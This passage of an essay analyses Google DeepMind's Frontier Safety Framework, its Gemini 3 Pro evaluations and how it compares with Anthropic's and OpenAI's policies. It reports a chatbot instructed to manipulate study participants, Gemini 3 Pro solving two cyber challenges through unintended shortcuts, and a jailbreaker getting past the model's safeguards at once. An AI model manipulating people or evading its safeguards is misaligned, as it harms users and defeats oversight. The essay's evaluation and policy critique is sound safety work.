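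In cybersecurity, Mowshowitz pointed to a jump from 6 of 12 hard challenges solved by Gemini 2.5 Pro to 11 by Gemini 3 Pro. Google's figures confirm the jump, but the two scores are not strictly comparable. Google counted a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded, and gave Gemini 3 Pro 75 attempts at each, compared with 100 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It also gave Gemini 3 Pro more steps per attempt and extra tools, including web search, so some of the improvement may come from the tools. That is only mildly reassuring, since real attackers have tools too and the older models' scores may have been too low.

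Gemini 3 Pro solved two of the eleven through shortcuts the designers had not intended. Mowshowitz found this more worrying and wrote that Google had confirmed the model could have solved them properly. This slightly overstates Google's finding, since its experts read the transcripts and judged that the model was likely capable of doing so.

Google decided that the model was below the CCL partly because it solved none of 13 new challenges, which simulate complete attacks with several stages. Mowshowitz mocked the idea that a model that passed the old test was fine because it failed a new one that nobody outside could see. Google did describe the new challenges in outline, and it was right to prepare a harder test, because a warning test is supposed to become too easy before a model reaches the threshold. The weakness is in the scoring, because a model that completes most stages of every attack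 still gets zero. The score could therefore stay at zero and then rise sharply with little warning. Google called the results preliminary and published no scores for partial progress.

The manipulation study had 610 participants. Some talked to a chatbot that Google had told to persuade them and allowed to use manipulative techniques, while others read flashcards with common arguments on the topic. Google compared the groups using odds ratios. Mowshowitz cited two of these, 3.44 and 3.57, and objected that they mean little without the baseline, the share of flashcard readers who changed their minds. He was right, because an odds ratio of 3.5 could mean that the chatbot raised this share from 1% to about 3%, or from 50% to about 78%. The text of Google's report doesn't give the baseline.

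Mowshowitz also argued that the study could not separate the effect of the manipulative techniques from that of ordinary persuasion, because the chatbot's instructions covered both. This criticism is fair, but he was wrong to say the comparison group received no persuasion, since the flashcards argued for or against a position. Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3 Pro was not more effective than Gemini 2.5 Pro by a statistically significant margin, and that the results were far below the alert threshold, which it did not specify. It also reported that the newer model used manipulative cues more often, but did not say how often.

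Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, an earlier model, had reached the CBRN alert threshold, and for a time Google could not rule out that it had reached the CCL. Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the alert threshold, even though it did better than Deep Think on one set of biology questions and showed no significant change on a test of virology troubleshooting. Google explained that version 3.0 of the framework was "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm". Version 2.0 had defined the CCL as significant help with scientific protocols that substantially increased someone's ability to cause mass casualties. Version 3.0 replaced this with the test of expected harm at severe scale that version 3.1 still uses.

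There is a good argument for the change. Google's experts found that Gemini 3 Pro mostly saved people time and rarely gave them enough detail to act on, and multiple-choice scores are weak evidence of whether a novice could do the laboratory work. But the change removed an alert that a similar model had triggered months earlier. Google kept its safeguards in place as a precaution, so this did not immediately weaken protection. Version 3.1 now states that Google may respond to an alert by updating the threshold if it judges that the model is still far from the CCL and the risks remain acceptable.

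Mowshowitz thought Google was relying on the model's lack of tacit knowledge, the practical know-how people pick up in a laboratory. He saw no good plan for noticing when a model began to acquire it, and doubted that this would happen gradually enough for the tests to catch. He had made the same objection to the sixfold intervals. Google has a partial answer. It considered early results from a randomised trial in which novices did physical laboratory work with help from AI models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. Such a trial can measure practical help directly, but this one involved an older model, and Google did not publish the results in its report.

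Google also did not publish results showing how well Gemini 3 Pro's safeguards worked. It described attempts by internal and external teams to break them but gave no success rates. It listed its security measures without saying which security level they met. Mowshowitz noted that Pliny, a well-known jailbreaker, got past the safeguards right away, as happens with every release.

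## Did it bind DeepMind, and how did it compare with Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies?

DeepMind was careful about how much it promised in version 1.0, writing only that it was "aiming" to test its models at set intervals. Some form of the word "aim" appears seven times. The word "commit" never appears, as Stein-Perlman pointed out in *DeepMind’s “Frontier Safety Framework” is weak and unambitious* and Mowshowitz repeated in *On DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework*.

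Counting words proves little by itself, because Google also wrote that it "will" define warning tests and "will" formulate a response plan when a model passes them, which most readers would take as a promise. Stein-Perlman argued more convincingly that the framework was too imprecise for DeepMind to commit to even if it had wanted to. DeepMind could have promised to run its tests on schedule, but not to apply particular safeguards in response to particular results, because it had not yet decided what those safeguards would be. He thought it helpful for companies to describe their plans, but wanted them to make hard commitments too and to keep the two clearly separate.

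He also noticed that DeepMind had not offered to publish its test results or to announce when a model reached a threshold. It was only exploring internal policies on alerting outside bodies. This gap matters at least as much as the choice of verb, because outsiders cannot hold a company to its planned response to a test result they never see.

### Where the review was too generous

Mowshowitz read the framework as firmer than it was in two places. One is the clause on safeguards that aren't ready in time, which he took as a promise to halt. DeepMind's wording is stricter than his summary about when the company would act, but looser about what it would do.

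DeepMind would act if a model reached the early warning threshold before the safeguards were ready, and this should happen before the model reaches the CCL. But DeepMind could run a more precise test instead of pausing, and a pause could cover only deployment or only development. If only the filters for public use weren't ready, DeepMind could keep training the model without releasing it.

Allowing an alternative to a halt is sensible because warning tests should go off early, so some alarms will be false. Stopping a training run would be wasteful if a finer test could show that the model was still far from the threshold. Either option also had to ensure appropriate safeguards for any model at a CCL. Read that way, the clause comes close to the promise Mowshowitz described.

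But the commitment then depends almost entirely on the word "appropriate", and in 2024 DeepMind had not said what was appropriate for any CCL. A company that wanted to carry on could have declared its existing safeguards good enough, and no outsider could have shown that it had broken the commitment.

Mowshowitz also wrote that the framework "explicitly applies to all of Google". Version 1.0 does not state this. In it, Google described the framework as a complement to its existing safety practices and referred to "our models" without specifying whose. But Mowshowitz was probably right that Google intended the framework to apply company-wide. In version 2.0, Google set out who must approve response plans "for Google models", and named a Google council alongside two at DeepMind. A researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) noted in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework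 v3.1* (2026) that version 3.1 refers to the company as Google instead of Google DeepMind.

Mowshowitz raised the point as a contrast with Microsoft. OpenAI's framework did not bind Microsoft, and he had little faith in the company's own procedures. Microsoft had claimed that a safety committee approved its tests of an early chatbot in India, then had to retract the claim.

Stein-Perlman's account is slightly less negative, because Microsoft had said that it and OpenAI jointly set capability thresholds and that, before release, a joint safety board reviewed models that reached them. But Microsoft had published neither the thresholds nor any details of past reviews, so its statement offered little reassurance. DeepMind is part of Google, so it had no equivalent problem with a separate company.

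### Three policies compared

Mowshowitz judged each of the three policies on how complete and concrete it was, where it set its thresholds, and whether the company would follow it, but he did not score them.

| Developer | In the policy's favour | Against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Promising apart from its gaps | ASL-4 and above still undefined, with no update after many months |
| OpenAI | Concrete, and "pretty good" if OpenAI followed its spirit | Critical thresholds too high; doubts about whether OpenAI would follow it; Microsoft not covered |
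| Google DeepMind | Treats AI research as a danger in its own right; no outside partner with a free hand | Covers only misuse; no safeguards matched to thresholds; aims instead of commitments |

Mowshowitz did not simply rank OpenAI's policy first for being more concrete, because he held that a framework is worth nothing if the company does not adhere to it. A strict policy protects nobody if the company drops it under pressure, and it may do some harm by reassuring people in the meantime. Besides the broken promise of computing power, he pointed to the departure of OpenAI's leading safety staff and the release of GPT-4o without a risk scorecard. He found the missing scorecard somewhat forgivable, because GPT-4o was arguably no stronger than GPT-4 except in handling other media, but he thought it set a bad precedent.

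Judging a policy only by whether the company adheres to it would favour the vaguest document, because a company that mostly states aims, as DeepMind did, can hardly fail to adhere to them. What the policy requires also matters. OpenAI's policy required more than DeepMind's, but Mowshowitz had less reason to believe that OpenAI would comply.

Anthropic had not yet defined its ASL-4 thresholds, and this caused an argument under Stein-Perlman's post. He had called Anthropic's policy "promising" and OpenAI's "unpromising". One commenter thought this might unfairly reward Anthropic for not engaging with the hardest part of the problem. OpenAI had at least given its best guess about models dangerous enough to act on their own, and the commenter had learned more from its document about how the company planned to handle risk. The commenter thought Anthropic had avoided criticism by leaving its thresholds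 undefined, and expected them to be too high as well once Anthropic wrote them.

Stein-Perlman replied that Anthropic's ASL-3 was reasonable, but OpenAI's thresholds and the commitments attached to them were not. Anthropic also treated internal use of a model like external use, while OpenAI had almost no protections for internal use. He agreed that if ASL-4 proved meaningless, Anthropic's policy would be at least as bad as OpenAI's. He gave Anthropic some credit for admitting the gap, but conceded that this was more useful for predicting future policies than for judging the current one.

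The commenter accepted nearly all of these points but disagreed with the overall verdict, which depends on whether leaving a blank is better than giving a bad answer. A blank leaves room for a good answer later, but it gives the company nothing to follow if a dangerous model is developed before then. Anthropic's case was stronger than DeepMind's because Anthropic had at least worked out the next level and attached safeguards to it.

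### The case against committing

A DeepMind staff member answered the complaint about commitments in the same comments. They said the company preferred to try the framework for a while and fix problems, because the science was at an early stage and best practice would change. It was already running the tests without an official commitment and had published results for Gemini 1.5. The staff member was glad that Google's leaders took commitments seriously and thought carefully about which to make, and cited Google's White House commitments as an example.

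Rohin Shah, who helped develop version 1.0 and now leads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, argued more broadly against firm commitments in a 2026 interview, speaking only for himself. One of his reasons is that ideas about what is safe keep changing. A few years earlier, many researchers wanted to add alignment papers to models' training data to make the models more useful for alignment research. More of them now want to filter such material out. A company that had committed to adding it would be stuck with a policy it thought harmful.

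Shah also thinks such commitments don't work, because a company can escape a promise made in a blog post if it wants to. He cited Anthropic, which put strong commitments in its first policy and later softened many of them. He thought the original language was a mistake and the softening was good. In his view, version 1.0 described what Google would actually do more accurately than a bolder document would have, and on this point he trusts Google's statements more than Anthropic's or OpenAI's. Soon after he spoke, Anthropic published a third version of its policy that mostly dropped the word "commitment".

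Shah instead wants outside evaluators to get enough access to audit a company's practices and publish their findings, probably with some redactions. He doubts this is politically feasible at present, so he supports detailed public scorecards as a substitute. His favourite is AI Lab Watch, which Stein-Perlman runs. He is wary even of a firm commitment to share information with outsiders, because results about biological weapons or algorithmic improvements could leak.

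His argument shows that a written promise cannot force a company to do anything, but not that promises have no effect. Mowshowitz could criticize OpenAI for breaking its promise only because the promise was public, and a company that expects such criticism has some reason to keep its word. A statement of aims gives critics much less to hold a company to. But audits would address Stein-Perlman's complaint about unpublished results better than firmer wording would, and they would help whether or not the company had committed to anything.

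Shah also acknowledged that his team only advises, and that if Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, disagrees with its recommendation, Pichai's decision stands. Shah objected to the idea that a safety team should need a veto, because it treats the team as the company's adversary. Operating without a veto may be healthy for a company, but it gives outsiders another reason to want an independent check on the result.

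### Gemini 2.5 Pro

In 2025 critics accused Google of breaking its commitments, including the White House ones that the staff member had mentioned. On 25 March Google released a public preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document describing how a developer built and tested a model. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, compared the omission with Google's promises. At the White House in July 2023, Google had pledged to publish reports on major public releases more powerful than the existing state of the art. In Seoul in May 2024, it had promised to be open about its risk assessments and to explain any role that governments and other outsiders played in them.

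Google responded on 2 April that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". It published a six-page model card about three weeks after the release and a longer report in late June. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter calling the delay "a troubling breach of trust", as Nolan (2025) reported in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*. The lawmakers also objected that Google would not confirm whether the UK AI Security Institute had taken part in testing.

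Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments, including those from Seoul, and that the institute and other outside testers had checked Gemini 2.5. It also said it had given the institute the model only after the March release, so the institute's checks could not have influenced the decision to release it.

The best defence of Google is that the pledges set no deadline for a report, and Google did eventually publish one. Some people in AI safety also thought the critics were wrong to focus on public release, since much of the risk comes from a company's internal use of a model before then. Shah argued in his interview that tests for dangerous capabilities need not precede every release, because progress is fairly continuous and a safety margin covers the gap since the last test.

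These points are a better answer to the charge that Google broke the exact terms of its pledges than to the charge that it ignored their purpose. A safety report is most useful when people can read it before they rely on a model. On the day of release, nobody outside the company could learn from a model card that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks. By Mowshowitz's standard, keeping a promise only to the letter has little value.

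Google probably did not breach the Frontier Safety Framework, however. Version 2.0, which was in force at the time, did not require Google to publish test results or tell the public anything else about a new model. Google only aimed to tell governments about a model that had reached a CCL and posed an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety.

### Later wording and the law

Google has made some parts of the framework firmer since 2024 and other parts weaker.

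| Issue | Version 1.0 | Version 2.0 | Version 3.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Testing | "Aiming" to test at set intervals | "Intend" to test regularly | Tests a new frontier model before its first external release, except for some low-risk releases |
| Safeguards not ready | "Would" hold deployment or development, or use additional protocols | The response plan "may involve" a hold | No separate rule on holds; lists conditions for acceptable risk |
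| Approval of releases | No fixed procedure | A corporate body must approve the safety case before general release of a model at a CCL | A "governance function" must approve external release of a model at a TCL or CCL |
| Other developers | No role | Google's adoption of the protocols "may depend" on theirs | Their models can affect what risk Google accepts |

Version 2.0 weakened the wording on holds, which is a real loss, since even in version 1.0's flexible clause Google said it would act if safeguards were late. In version 3.1, Google implies that a model should not go ahead unless it meets the conditions for acceptable risk. But one condition is that the model has the recommended level of security or that Google "otherwise" judges its security adequate, which gives Google a lot of discretion.

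The rule on releases is much firmer. Google may externally release a model that has reached a threshold "only after" internal approval, and it reviews its adherence to the framework at least once a year. The GovAI researcher still thought the governance section lacked detail, because Google does not say who can block a release or what happens when teams disagree. Version 2.0 had at least named the councils that might review a response plan.

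California's Senate Bill 53 now gives this wording legal force. Google is plainly one of the large developers the act covers, so it has been legally required to follow its own framework since the act took effect in January 2026. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers that sign it agree to write and implement a safety framework as a way of showing that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Google said in July 2025 that it would sign.

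Anthropic and OpenAI have written separate documents, such as OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), to meet these requirements. The GovAI researcher found no sign that Google had done the same and tentatively welcomed this. It probably means the Frontier Safety Framework itself has to satisfy the regulators.

A legal duty to follow a framework binds a company only to what the framework requires. Google would have a hard time defending a decision to release a model at a CCL without internal approval, because the text plainly rules that out. A regulator would find it much harder to prove that Google's security was inadequate, because Google only recommends the security levels and reserves the right to judge exceptions. The law therefore makes it riskier for Google to ignore its framework, but it also gives the company a reason to keep the wording loose.

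Anthropic and OpenAI also leave themselves a lot of discretion. Anthropic's first policy included the commitment to pause, but the company substantially rewrote that policy in February 2026, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* (2026). The version in force since July relies heavily on published Risk Reports, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern Anthropic, can request outside reviews of them. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company does not deploy a model at the "high" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, but its leaders can reject the safety group's advice. OpenAI began rewriting that framework in August 2026, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) said that developers should have to produce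 structured safety documentation before continuing frontier training, but it called full safety cases an "aspirational north star". By November, OpenAI required a review before a model moved from research to staff use or from staff use to release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Even so, OpenAI paused some frontier training in August, and Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.
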